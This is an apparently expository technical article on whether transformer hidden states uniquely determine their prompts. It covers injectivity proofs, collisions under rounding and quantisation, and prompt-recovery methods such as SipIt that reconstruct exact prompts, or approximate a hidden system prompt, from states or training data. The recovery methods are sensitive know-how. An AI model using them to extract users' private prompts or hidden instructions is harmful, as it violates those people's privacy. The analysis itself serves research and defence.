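The factor 1 − 2η is the Jacobian determinant of the step, which measures how much the step scales small areas (or volumes, when there are more weights). At η = 0.5 it is zero, and the step flattens the whole plane onto the line p₁ = p₂. At η = 0.1 it is 0.8, so the step shrinks areas but can't flatten a region with positive area onto a line. Weights that had a density before the step therefore still have one afterwards.

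In a transformer the step is

θ ↦ θ − η∇L(θ),

where L is the loss, and its determinant varies with θ. But the determinant is itself a real-analytic function of the weights. If it is nonzero at even one point, it can be zero only on a set of measure zero.

Nikolaou and colleagues check the point where all the weights are zero. The model there gives every token the same probability, and the determinant comes to

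(1 − η²‖w‖²)^d,

where d is the number of entries in a hidden state and w is the uniform distribution minus the target distribution. The length of w is always below 1, so the determinant is positive for every step size between 0 and 1. With 768 entries and a step size of 0.0001, it is about 0.99999.

The theorem limits the step size for this reason. The limit is stricter than the argument needs, because the determinant at this point is zero only if η is exactly 1/‖w‖. The example with η = 0.5 shows that a step size below 1 isn't enough for every model and loss, so the calculation for the transformer is necessary.

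Wherever the determinant is nonzero, the step is invertible on a small enough patch of weight space. Countably many such patches cover all the weights except a set of measure zero. In each patch, only a measure-zero set of weights can land in the collision set after the step. So if the weights have a probability density before a step, they still have one after it, and after any finite number of steps. The proof holds for any choice of training examples at each step, even an adversarial one.

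It doesn't extend to infinitely many steps. In the two-token model with η = 0.1, the weights never become equal, but they approach equality in the limit.

### How close can two states be?

After those 100 steps, "ab" and "ba" still have different states, which is enough to satisfy the theorem, but the difference is tiny. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that for any finite set of candidates, the margin, meaning the smallest distance between any two candidates' states, is positive with probability one. They give no lower bound on it, so the theorem alone doesn't show whether a computer that rounds its numbers could still tell two states apart.

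For all possible prompts together, no useful lower bound can exist once the prompts are long. Suppose N states with d entries each lie in a ball of radius R, and the smallest distance between any two is δ. Balls of radius δ/2 around the states don't overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius R + δ/2. Comparing volumes gives

δ ≤ 2R / (N^(1/d) − 1).

If hidden states have 768 entries and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, at least two prompts of 768 tokens must have states within about R/16,000 of each other. For prompts ten times as long, at least two must have states closer than 10⁻⁴⁴R. Most of these prompts are gibberish, so the states of ordinary texts could be much further apart. But a guarantee that covers every prompt can be no stronger than the closest pair allows.

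The proof also gives no quick way to find the prompt behind a last-token state, and it doesn't rule out collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues describe two ways to construct a collision by hand. If two tokens have exactly the same embedding, prompts that differ only by swapping one for the other have the same states. If two positions have the same position vector, someone could tune the remaining weights to suppress every other sign of position, so that some prompts that differ only at those positions collide. These are the transformer versions of e_a = e_b and p₁ = p₂.

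Anyone who can edit the weights after training can copy one embedding over another. The theorem doesn't apply to the edited model, because its weights no longer come directly from random initialization and gradient descent.

### Why can the same layers reach every vector?

This theorem is compatible with a result in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025), which proves that the layers of GPT-style transformers are almost always surjective, meaning that every possible output has an input that produces it. Some of those inputs don't come from any prompt, because a model has only finitely many possible prompts and these can't produce infinitely many different vectors.

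The two theorems concern different inputs. Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem allows any vectors as input, but a prompt can supply only the embeddings of actual tokens, with their positions, and almost no vectors correspond to a token.

Their proof relies on the fact that normalisation acts only on a copy of the running vector x. Each part of a layer has the form

g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x,

where f is the attention or the feedforward network. To reach a target y, one needs an x with

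x = y − f(LN(x)).

Normalised vectors have limited length, so the length of f(LN(x)) never exceeds some number M. This means y − f(LN(x)) is always within M of y, so the function that takes x to y − f(LN(x)) maps a large enough ball around the origin into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map from a ball to itself has at least one fixed point, and here that point is an x that produces y. The same argument works for a whole sequence of vectors, and a stack of surjective layers is surjective.

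A function can be surjective but not injective on all inputs, yet injective on the few that matter. For example, x³ − x takes every real value, and it equals 0 at −1, 0 and 1. If the only allowed inputs are 0.5, 2 and 3, the outputs are −0.375, 6 and 24. These outputs are all different, so the function is injective on those inputs, though it is no longer surjective onto the real numbers.

Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrate the effect on GPT-2. They choose the input vectors directly and get its last layer to produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article, which GPT-2 can't have seen in training. They caution against taking a model's ability to produce a sentence as evidence that the sentence was in its training data, especially when someone has manipulated the inputs.

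This result also means that finding continuous input vectors that exactly reproduce a set of hidden states doesn't show that a prompt produced them. Such vectors exist for any set of numbers, even random ones. To recover a prompt, a search over continuous vectors has to end with real tokens whose own hidden states match.

### Do different prompts also give different predictions?

Two different last-token states could in principle still give the same next-token probabilities. The final normalisation can map them to the same vector. Softmax, the last step, can also remove the difference between them, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change its output. For example, the scores (1, 2) and (2, 3) give the same probabilities.

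*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, September 2026) extended the theorem to these probabilities. The map from weights to probabilities is still real-analytic, so it is again enough to find, for each pair of prompts, one choice of weights that gives them different probabilities. Hu and colleagues start from Nikolaou and colleagues' construction and choose the embeddings so that the two prompts' final vectors, u and u′, still differ after normalisation.

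The model scores each token by taking the dot product of the final vector and that token's row in an output matrix. Hu and colleagues suggest using u as the row for one token, u′ as the row for another, and zeros for the rest. If u = (1, −1) and u′ = (−1, 1), these two tokens score 2 and −2 for one prompt, and −2 and 2 for the other, so the prompts produce different probabilities. The same argument about training applies, and Hu and colleagues describe the extension as an immediate consequence, subject to all the original caveats.

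Hu and colleagues wanted the result so they could study subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that has no visible connection to that trait. In the standard experiment, a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) tells a model to love cats, and the model then continues lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers can also come to prefer cats. Hu and colleagues asked whether the numbers determine the system prompt.

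With unlimited data from the model's exact probabilities, they do. Let s* be the true system prompt and s a candidate. The average loss when the original model predicts the data with s in place of s* is

L(s) = constant + average of KL(p_s* ‖ p_s),

where p_s* and p_s are the model's output probabilities under the two prompts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only if they are the same. Since different prompts give different probabilities, only the true prompt reaches the minimum.

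Real datasets are finite, and researchers filter them and often leave out unlikely tokens when sampling. Searching through all possible prompts is also impractical. In 18 of 20 runs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hu and colleagues' search method found a prompt that named the right animal, but it recovered only the approximate meaning of the instruction. The true prompt fit the data best, with an average loss of 0.410, but the search didn't find it. The prompts it did find had an average loss of 0.437, compared with 0.523 for an empty prompt.

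## Does the theorem hold for the models people run?

The proof treats weights and hidden-state entries as real numbers with unlimited precision. Computers store these numbers in a fixed number of bits, often 16 or fewer, so two states that differ in exact arithmetic can become equal after rounding. Many current models also encode position in a way the proof doesn't cover, and their training often includes steps the proof leaves out.

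### Long prompts have to collide

With a fixed number of bits, a last-token state can take only finitely many values. In GPT-2 small it has 768 entries. At 16 bits each, they hold 768 × 16 = 12,288 bits, so at most 2^12,288 different states exist. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and picking one of them takes log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.617 bits. Prompts of T tokens therefore outnumber the states as soon as

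15.617 × T > 12,288,

which first happens at T = 787. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens, so some of its prompts must share a last-token state, whatever its weights are. This is back-of-the-envelope arithmetic, not a result of Nikolaou and colleagues, and it doesn't contradict their theorem, which assumes exact numbers.

| Model | Bits per entry | Bits in the last-token state | Collisions certain from | Longest prompt |
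|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 16 | 12,288 | 787 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| GPT-2 small | 32 | 24,576 | 1,574 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 65,536 | 3,863 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 131,072 | 7,725 tokens | 131,072 tokens |

Storing GPT-2's states in 32 bits would push the limit beyond its longest prompt. It would make little difference for Llama-3.1-8B, whose tokens carry about 17 bits each, because its prompts can be much longer.

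The count shows that collisions exist, but we can infer very little from it about ordinary text, since nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish. Suppose that grammar and sense leave a writer about 16 equally likely choices for each token, or 4 bits. Readable texts would then outnumber GPT-2's possible states at 16-bit precision only beyond 3,072 tokens, three times its longest prompt. For Llama, the threshold would be 16,384 tokens, which its prompts can exceed, so some long readable texts would have to collide too.

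Even so, nobody is likely to find such a pair by chance. If prompts were spread evenly over GPT-2's 2^12,288 possible states, it would take about 10^1,850 random prompts before a collision became likely.

The counting argument doesn't apply to the full set of states, one for each position, because that set grows with the prompt. Each additional token adds 15.6 bits to the choice of prompt and 12,288 bits to the states, so the states always have enough bits to distinguish all prompts of any given length. Two prompts could still produce the same states, but the counting argument doesn't show that any must.

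### One token, repeated

Even without rounding, a decoder that adds no position vectors can give two prompts the same last-token state, as the pair "no" and "no no" showed. Llama, Mistral and Gemma models add no such vectors and use rotary positions instead. These rotate the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on the position, so the score between two tokens depends on how far apart they are.

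But the vectors that attention averages are not rotated, so without a start token the two prompts still collide under every choice of weights, as do prompts with any other number of copies.

The theorem assumes a learned vector for each position, and its proof relies on these vectors to tell prompts apart. GPT-2 has such vectors, so the proof fits its design. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran experiments on Llama, Mistral and Gemma, but the proof as written doesn't cover those models.

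*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) shows that, for a given layer and set of prompts, either almost every choice of weights makes the model injective or none does. If the set contains both "no" and "no no", no choice of weights makes a rotary decoder without a start token injective, because those two prompts collide whatever the weights. The rotary calculation is smooth, so smoothness alone doesn't guarantee injectivity. The same decoder could still be injective on a smaller set, such as all prompts of exactly 100 tokens.

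A start token before every prompt breaks the tie because it changes the proportions of tokens, and attention depends on proportions, not counts. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. In a transformer with no position information, where every token sees the whole text, "10" and "1100" get the same representation because each is half zeros.

"No" and "no no" are both 100% "no". Put a start token in front, and suppose that attention weighs all tokens equally. The start token then makes up a half of the first average and a third of the second. With b for its vector and v for the vector computed from "no", the two averages are

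½b + ½v and ⅓b + ⅔v,

which differ by (b − v)/6. They are equal only if b = v, and random weights avoid that with probability one.

This removes one family of collisions, but it doesn't extend the proof to rotary models. That proof would still need, for every other pair of prompts, a choice of weights that separates the two prompts without using position vectors as markers.

### Long runs drift together

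The start token's help fades as the run gets longer. After k copies of "no", its share of the average is 1/(k + 1), so adding one more copy changes that share by

1/((k + 1)(k + 2)).

The change is a sixth for k = 1, about 1/2,650 for k = 50 and about a millionth for k = 1,000. In exact arithmetic it never reaches zero, but many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. If the start token contributes 0 and each "no" contributes 1, fifty copies average 50/51 ≈ 0.9804 and fifty-one copies average 51/52 ≈ 0.9808. bfloat16 stores both as 0.98046875.

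Barbero and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call representational collapse. They compare a prompt of n tokens with the same prompt with its last token repeated once. If the influence of position fades to zero with distance and all the vectors stay bounded, the difference between the two last-token states approaches zero as n grows.

In the proof, the two final tokens have the same embedding, so their states can differ only through attention. Each token's share of attention shrinks as the prompt grows, so the extra copy gets a vanishing share and barely changes the shares of the other tokens. The two states are therefore almost equal after the first layer, and the same argument applies to the next layer.

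The two theorems are compatible. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the distance isn't zero for prompts up to some maximum length, while the distance in the collapse theorem tends to zero as the length grows. Beyond some length, a computer with limited precision can't distinguish the hidden states.

Barbero and colleagues compared the final-layer states of Gemma 7B on pairs of prompts that asked how many ones were in a string of ones, where the second string had one more than the first. At about 50 digits, the difference between the two states was already close to the limit of the machine's precision. When the strings were random digits ending in either a single 1 or two 1s, the difference shrank much more slowly, though it still fell as the strings grew.

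When they asked Gemma to copy a long string of ones, the states collapsed in the same way, but adding a comma after every third digit kept them well apart. In terms of the averages above, the commas keep the text from being nearly all one token.

The assumption about position is the weakest part of the theorem. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that the influence of rotary positions may not always fade with distance, as later work has shown. They rely instead on experiments, including one on a single untrained attention layer, where the states converged under every position scheme they tried. Together with the Gemma measurements, this result is good evidence that collapse happens in practice, but it doesn't show how long a run a particular model can handle.

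Their tests of what a model answers are harder to interpret. When asked for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero, Gemini 1.5 began to answer "one" at around 300 digits. A hint that the digit might not be a one improved the answers considerably. A wrong answer doesn't require a collision, because two different states can lead to the same most likely token.

Barbero and colleagues also recommend sliding-window attention, in which each position looks back only a fixed number of tokens. This stops attention from spreading ever more thinly. But if every layer has a window of w tokens, counting the current one, then after L layers the last-token state depends only on the last

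L(w − 1) + 1

tokens. Two prompts that agree on all of those have exactly the same last-token state, whatever came earlier. With 32 layers and a window of 4,096, that is the last 131,041 tokens. Gemma 2, which they cite as an example, avoids this hard limit because it keeps full attention in every other layer.

### What happens with ordinary text

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in 100,000 prompts drawn from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed collection called the Pile, and Python code. They compared the last-token states of all of the roughly 5 billion pairs and found no collision in any model at any layer. The table gives the distance between the states of the closest two prompts.

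| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Their graphs mark 10⁻⁶ as the distance below which a pair would count as a collision. The formal test checked whether every entry of the two states agreed to within about one part in 100,000. That tolerance is sensible for 32-bit numbers, but bfloat16 is much coarser, with neighbouring values almost 0.008 apart just above 1.

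The distances grow with depth, but so do the lengths of the vectors. In models from the Llama-3 and Qwen families, von Strauss divided the distances by the average length of the states at each layer and found that the ratio stayed roughly constant. Deeper layers mostly scale up the vectors and the distances between them together, which helps against a fixed amount of noise but not against rounding that scales with the numbers.

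In GPT-2 small and a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the smallest distance rose quickly with prompt length over the first few tokens and then levelled off.

The prompts with the closest states were nearly identical. For Llama and Mistral, they were usually fragments of Python code that differed only in the number of blank lines at the end. In one Llama pair, a few extra newline tokens moved the final state by 1.274. These pairs resemble the repeated-token case, which makes it more plausible that states are closest together when prompts contain repetition.

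Nikolaou and colleagues also ran a much larger search on GPT-2 small and the small Gemma model. They took the 10 prompts whose states were closest to those of other prompts, added each token in the vocabulary to them one at a time, and compared the resulting states. They report comparing more than 343 billion pairs per model. That figure fits Gemma, whose roughly 262,000 tokens form about 34 billion pairs per prompt, but GPT-2's smaller vocabulary would give only about 13 billion across all 10 prompts.

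Again there were no collisions. But if the count works this way, the two prompts in each pair differ only in their last token, which makes them easy to tell apart because that token's embedding goes directly into the state. The search tests whether someone who already knows the start of a prompt can identify the next token, which is what exact recovery requires, but not whether a change early in a long prompt still affects the state at the final position.

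In a smaller experiment, Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and ended each with the same request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". All the prompts lead to "dog" and share their last dozen or so tokens, so any difference between the passages has to reach the final position through attention. The two closest final-layer states were 3.5 apart in Mistral, 6.2 in Llama and 18.9 in Phi-4-mini.

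These searches are good evidence that collisions are very rare in text like the samples. If one pair in a hundred million collided, 5 billion comparisons should have turned up about 50 collisions. But the searches can't show that no collisions exist. The counting argument proves that some 787-token prompts collide in GPT-2 when the states are stored at 16-bit precision, and a random sample of any realistic size would still be expected to miss them. Finding a worst case requires either an argument about the architecture or a deliberate search, like the one Barbero and colleagues did with strings of ones.

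### Rounding the weights

To save memory, people often run language models with quantised weights, which are stored in 8 or even 4 bits. The theorem no longer applies, because rounded weights don't come from a continuous distribution. In the earlier two-token model, "ab" and "ba" collide when the position weights p₁ and p₂ are equal. The prompts don't collide with weights of 0.52 and 0.49, but they do after rounding to one decimal, which makes both weights 0.5.

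A large model has so many weights that two of them rounding to the same value rarely matters. Two tokens would become interchangeable only if every entry in one token's embedding rounded to the same value as the corresponding entry in the other's. Rounding the weights also needn't reduce the number of possible hidden states, since a model with 4-bit weights can still compute 16-bit states.

Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after quantising the weights of three models. The smallest last-layer distances even rose.

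| Model | 32-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.274 | 6.597 | 2.281 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.136 | 2.692 | 1.748 |
| Phi-4-mini | 8.780 | 20.956 | 18.368 |

They write that quantisation more than doubles the distances. That is true of all three models at 8 bits but only of Phi-4-mini at 4 bits, where the distances grow by about 79% for Llama and 54% for Mistral. Larger distances don't show that quantised models separate prompts better, because rounding the weights may have changed the length of the state vectors.

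The 32-bit column ought to agree with the last-layer column of the earlier table, but it doesn't. Llama's minimum distance is 0.620 in the earlier table and 1.274 in this one, while Mistral's is 1.274 in the earlier table and 1.136 in this one. Nikolaou and colleagues don't explain the difference. Different samples of prompts could account for it, since a minimum depends on the single closest pair. A copying error is also possible, because 1.274 appears beside Mistral in one table and Llama in the other, and the appendix gives it as the distance for the Llama pair with extra newlines. None of these values is close to zero, so the conclusion about collisions stands, but comparisons between the columns may be unreliable.

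Models with rounded weights still allow exact recovery of short prompts, as the recovery experiments show.

### Rounding the hidden states

Rounding the hidden states themselves is more dangerous, because it can merge nearby vectors directly. If the two closest states are separated by a margin m, all states stay distinct as long as rounding moves each one by less than m/2. Von Strauss proves that this limit cannot be raised, because moving the two closest states to their midpoint makes them equal.

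Rounding to multiples of a step δ moves each entry by at most δ/2. A state with d entries therefore moves by at most √d × δ/2, and no collision can occur if

δ < m/√d.

In von Strauss's experiment, the step was 2R/(2^b − 1), where b is the number of bits and R is the largest absolute value of any entry in any state at that layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries per state, so the margin has to exceed √4,096 = 64 steps. That is a little over half of R at 8 bits and more than 8.5 times R at 4 bits.

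Von Strauss looked for collisions, meaning pairs of stored vectors that were identical in every bit, in Llama-3 and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. The inputs were film reviews and web text, drawn from a pool of 100,000 texts. The models ran in bfloat16, and their states had no collisions at that precision or after rounding to 8 bits. At 4 bits, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers.

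The searches in 32 bits did not cover bfloat16, the precision many models run in. The bfloat16 result shows that this precision is enough to keep the hidden states of ordinary prompts distinct, at least in these samples. But each test set contained prompts of a single length, so it could not include the kinds of pair most likely to have close hidden states, such as "no" and "no no", or two code fragments that differ only by a newline at the end.

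The 4-bit collisions come more from how the rounding works than from a shortage of bits. Even at 4 bits per entry, a Llama state can hold 16,384 bits, while a 512-token prompt, the usual length in these tests, contains only about 8,700. But a single extreme entry sets the rounding step for the whole layer. If the largest entry is 15, the step is 2, and every entry between −1 and 1 becomes zero. Von Strauss notes that using separate scales for different entries, or limiting outliers, could reduce this loss of information.

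The formula also matches the collisions less closely than it appears to. Von Strauss reports that the 8-bit condition is consistent with the measurements at every layer, while the 4-bit condition fails in the deeper layers, where the collisions occur. But the reported margins exclude the closest 1% of nearest-neighbour distances to limit the influence of outliers. Injectivity depends on those smallest distances, so the guarantee requires the true minimum.

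A second measure tracks how far a state moves for each token that changes. For prompts s and s′ of the same length, it is

‖r(s) − r(s′)‖ / (number of positions where s and s′ differ),

and its smallest possible value is called the co-Lipschitz constant. Von Strauss estimated it from 50,000 random pairs per layer, using the value that only 1% of pairs fall below, and found that it usually drops as prompts get longer. On this view, long prompts are closer to colliding.

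That conclusion is less reliable than the collision counts. Two random texts differ at almost every position, so doubling their length roughly doubles the denominator. If the distance between the states stays the same, the ratio halves. A fairer test would be to change one token in a long prompt and measure how far the state moves.

### What the proof leaves out of training

The theorem covers plain gradient descent with exact numbers. Von Strauss argues that it extends to Adam, a widely used training method that keeps running averages of past gradients, if one treats those averages as part of the model's state. The same paper lists some common practices that remain outside the proof:

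- Clipping limits weights or gradients to a maximum size. If no weight may exceed 1, values of 1.3 and 1.7 both become exactly 1, and two position weights that used to differ are now equal. Clipping a gradient only shortens the step, so it needn't merge anything, but the update is no longer smooth.
- Projection moves the weights back into an allowed set after a step. If that set is thin, such as a plane in three-dimensional space, a whole volume of possible weights lands on it. The weights then no longer have a density, which the proof needs.
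- Low-precision training stores the weights themselves in few bits. The possible weights form a finite grid, and any finite set has measure zero, so the proof's distinction between typical and exceptional weights disappears.

Strictly speaking, the last point applies to all training on real computers, even in 32 bits, so collisions have a small probability rather than zero. Bfloat16 has 128 values from 1 up to 2, so two weights drawn uniformly from them would have a 1 in 128 chance of matching. For two embeddings of 768 such entries, the chance would be about 1 in 10^1,618.

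Training doesn't draw weights evenly, and it could in principle push states together. Von Strauss checked for this by training a small GPT-2 model from scratch and measuring its final-layer states during training. The distance between close neighbours, relative to the length of the state vectors, stayed at about 0.2, with no steady drift towards zero.

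## How can the exact prompt be recovered, and what does it take?

Even if every prompt has its own hidden states, recovering the text from them still requires a method. Nikolaou and colleagues provide one for decoders, called SipIt (Sequential Inverse Prompt via Iterative Updates). It recovers the prompt one token at a time by running candidates through the model and comparing the resulting hidden states with the ones obtained.

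### One unknown token at a time

A decoder's state at position t depends only on the tokens up to t, so an observer who already knows the first t − 1 tokens only has to find token t. They append a candidate token, run the model up to the layer the states came from, and compare the result with the state they hold. If the two match, they accept the candidate and move on to the next position. Otherwise they try another token.

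Suppose a toy decoder has three tokens, with the embeddings a = (0, 0), b = (4, 0) and c = (0, 3). Its hidden state at each position is the token's own embedding plus half the embedding of the token before it:

hₜ = e(sₜ) + ½ e(sₜ₋₁).

The first position has no earlier token, so its state is just the embedding of the token there. The secret prompt is "ba", and the observer has its two states, (4, 0) and (2, 0).

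At position 1, the candidates a, b and c would give (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3), and only b matches. At position 2, the observer puts b in front of each candidate, which adds (2, 0) to the candidate's embedding.

| Candidate after b | Its state | Distance from the observed (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 0) | 0 |
| b | (6, 0) | 4 |
| c | (2, 3) | 3 |

The second token is a, so the prompt is "ba". Identifying the second token requires knowing the first. The vector (2, 0) is exactly halfway between the embeddings of a and b, so a lookup that ignored the context couldn't choose between them.

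The injectivity theorem covers any two prompts, but SipIt only has to distinguish prompts that are identical except for their last token. This narrower case is the easy one in the proof, and it doesn't depend on position vectors. The problem with "no" and "no no" in rotary models doesn't affect SipIt, because it only compares prompts of the same length. The collisions that must exist among GPT-2's 787-token prompts needn't affect it either, because each position has only 50,257 candidates.

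### Why a little noise does no harm

Stored or transmitted states may differ slightly from the ones the observer computes. Suppose the second state in the example arrives as (2.6, 0.8) instead of (2, 0). No candidate matches exactly, but the correct one, a, is at distance √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1, while c is at about 2.28 and b at about 3.49. An observer who accepts any candidate within a distance of 1.2 still accepts only a.

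The two candidates closest to each other at this position, a and c, are 3 apart, so the margin is 3. If the noise is shorter than 1.5, the noisy state is less than 1.5 from the right candidate. By the triangle inequality, it is more than 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 from every other candidate, so the right one is always the closest. With more noise, a wrong candidate can be closer. If the state arrived as (2, 1.6), it would be 1.6 from a but only 1.4 from c, and the observer would choose c, the wrong token.

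Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SipIt recovers the whole prompt with probability one if the noise at every position is smaller than half the margin between the candidates there.

Noise in the hidden states doesn't build up along the prompt. The observer computes each new set of candidates from the tokens already accepted, and those tokens are exactly right even if the states that identified them were slightly off.

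The observer doesn't know the margin in advance, so they have to choose how close a match must be. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest either starting with a strict tolerance and loosening it only if no token passes, or setting the tolerance from other hidden states at the same layer.

They also measured margins in GPT-2 small by trying 1,000 possible next tokens after each of 100 prompts and finding the smallest distance between any two of the resulting states. This distance averaged 1.85 after the first layer and 4.64 after the last. A tolerance of half the average distance would allow an error of about 0.03 to 0.08 in each of the state's 768 entries. The true tolerance is lower, because the full vocabulary has fifty times as many candidates and some prompts have smaller margins than the average.

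### How many trials it takes

For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of |V| tokens, SipIt needs at most T × |V| trials, or about a million for a 20-token prompt in GPT-2. The running time also depends on how long the model takes to process each candidate.

Trying tokens in random order would take half the vocabulary per position on average. SipIt uses gradients to try likely tokens sooner. It puts a free vector x, which need not be any token's embedding, in the unknown position and measures how far the resulting state F(x) is from the observed state h:

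½ ‖F(x) − h‖².

The gradient of this quantity gives the direction to move x that shrinks the mismatch fastest. After each step, SipIt tests the untried token whose embedding is closest to x. If that token fails, SipIt takes another step.

In the toy example, F(x) is x + (2, 0) and h is (2, 0), so the gradient is x. If x starts at c's embedding, (0, 3), a step of size 0.8 moves it to (0, 0.6), where the closest token is a. In a real network, the path is not straight, so the search usually takes many steps. The gradients affect only the order in which SipIt tests tokens. Since it never tests a token twice, it eventually reaches the right one even if the gradients are misleading.

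### How well it works

Nikolaou and colleagues recovered every token of every prompt in their tests, which ran on a single A100 graphics processor.

| Model and search order | Prompts | Mean time per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, gradient order | 100 prompts of 20 tokens | 28 s |
| GPT-2 small, random order | 100 prompts of 20 tokens | 3,890 s |
| GPT-2, gradient order | 150 prompts of 100 tokens | 107 to 146 s |
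| Mistral-7B, 4-bit weights, gradient order | 50 prompts of 10 tokens | 112 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit weights, gradient order | 50 prompts of 10 tokens | 549 s |

A tenth of the 20-token prompts and a third of the 100-token prompts were random strings of tokens, so the method doesn't depend on the text making sense. Trying candidates in gradient order made the search about 140 times faster than trying them in random order. In both larger models, SipIt tested only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token, or roughly 60 candidates in Mistral and 270 in Llama. Running time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last.

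The 4-bit test is weaker evidence about noise than it may seem. Nikolaou and colleagues present it as a check that SipIt tolerates errors from rounded weights, but their description suggests that the search uses the same 4-bit model that produced the states. If so, the candidates' states would contain the same rounding errors as the target, and the right token would still match. A harder test would compute the states with 4-bit weights and search with the full-precision model.

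At 55 seconds per token, the rate for Llama, recovering a 4,000-token prompt would take about two and a half days. That is slow for reading a stream of other people's prompts, but not for recovering one valuable document.

### Committing to a token only once

SipIt checks a real token after every gradient step. Słowikowski and Majewski delayed the check. For each position in GPT-2 small, they adjusted the free vector for up to K steps, then ran the C tokens with the closest embeddings through the model in order and kept the first whose state matched. If none matched, they kept the closest token.

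On 10-token passages of web text, this recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly with K = 1,000 and C = 2,000, and 97.5% with K = 2,000 and C = 10,000. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the improvement to the longer candidate list (C), but the number of steps (K) also doubled. In another of their experiments, 2,000 steps with the shorter list gave about 84%, so the extra steps may account for around half the gain.

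They also ran the published SipIt code on 100 of the same kind of prompts, which gives an independent check of its accuracy.

| Method | Exact match | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| SipIt | 100% | 0.65 s |
| Single commitment, C = 2,000 | 73% | 17.8 s |
| Single commitment, C = 10,000 | 96% | 30.6 s |

SipIt is faster because it can stop as soon as a tested token matches, while the other method often runs for the maximum number of steps before stopping.

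Most failures were on common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that these tokens have many close neighbours among the embeddings, so a small error selects the wrong token. They infer that names, technical terms and random passwords may be easier to recover than ordinary prose.

That would matter a lot for privacy, but the evidence is thin. Of 542 wrong tokens, 417 began with a space, as most English words do in GPT-2's vocabulary. Common words would appear most often among the failures even if every token were equally hard to recover, so it would be more useful to compare failure rates for each kind of token. Many of the errors probably also result from earlier ones, because once one token is wrong, the observer computes all later candidates from the wrong prefix. About 149 of the 450 prompts contained a mistake, and these averaged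 between three and four wrong tokens each.

More usefully, an observer can tell whether a recovery succeeded without seeing the original text. If the observer in the toy example chose c as the second token, the model would give (2, 3) instead of the observed (2, 0). Słowikowski and Majewski added up such mismatches along each prompt. The total stayed around 10⁻¹¹ for correct recoveries, and by the end of the prompt it was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed ones. They present this check as an advantage of committing once, but anyone with the weights can run a finished reconstruction through the model and make the same comparison. SipIt makes it at every position and accepts a token only if the states match.

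### What exact recovery requires

To guarantee the exact prompt, SipIt needs:

- the model's weights up to the layer in question, along with its vocabulary
- the number of that layer, although an observer could also try each layer in turn on the first token
- the full set of states from that layer, beginning at the first position
- noise below half the margin at every position
- a decoder, so that later tokens can't affect earlier states.

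Recovery has to begin at the first position. If a system prompt the observer can't see comes before the user's text, the observer needs either that prompt's wording or its hidden states, because every candidate has to follow the right prefix.

SipIt recovers a prompt from the hidden states at all positions, not from the last-token state alone. Mencattini and Nikolaou's slides on the work, *Injective and Invertible LLMs*, list full access to one layer's hidden states as an assumption. This requirement is easy to miss because the injectivity theorem is about the last-token state, and the paper presents SipIt as the theorem's practical counterpart.

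With only the last state, the observer in the toy example would have to test up to nine whole prompts instead of up to six single tokens. For a 20-token prompt from the same three-token vocabulary, those limits would be about 3.5 billion prompts and 60 tokens.

The guarantee also distinguishes SipIt from an earlier method by Thomas and colleagues (2025), which matches states in sequence too but scores the entire vocabulary before choosing each token.

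### Solving for every position at once

In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) search for all the tokens of a prompt at once. They replace the prompt with free vectors, adjust them until the model's hidden states match the observed ones, and then turn each vector into the token with the most similar embedding.

In shallow layers, they adjust the vectors directly. In deeper layers, the gradients became enormous, around 10¹² by layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, and the search failed. For these layers, they instead build each vector as a weighted sum of fixed basis vectors and adjust the weights, while a bounding function keeps the result within range. Llama-3-8B requires about 4,000 weights per token with this method. An older approach that gave every vocabulary token its own weight would need more than 120,000, and it recovered nothing in their tests on Llama-2.

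The table shows their results on 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers.

| Layer | What they adjusted | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The vectors | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| 8 | The vectors | 6.1% | 87.9 |
| 8 | Weights on basis vectors | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| 16 | Weights on basis vectors | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| 24 | Weights on basis vectors | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| 32 | Weights on basis vectors | 4.0% | 56.0 |

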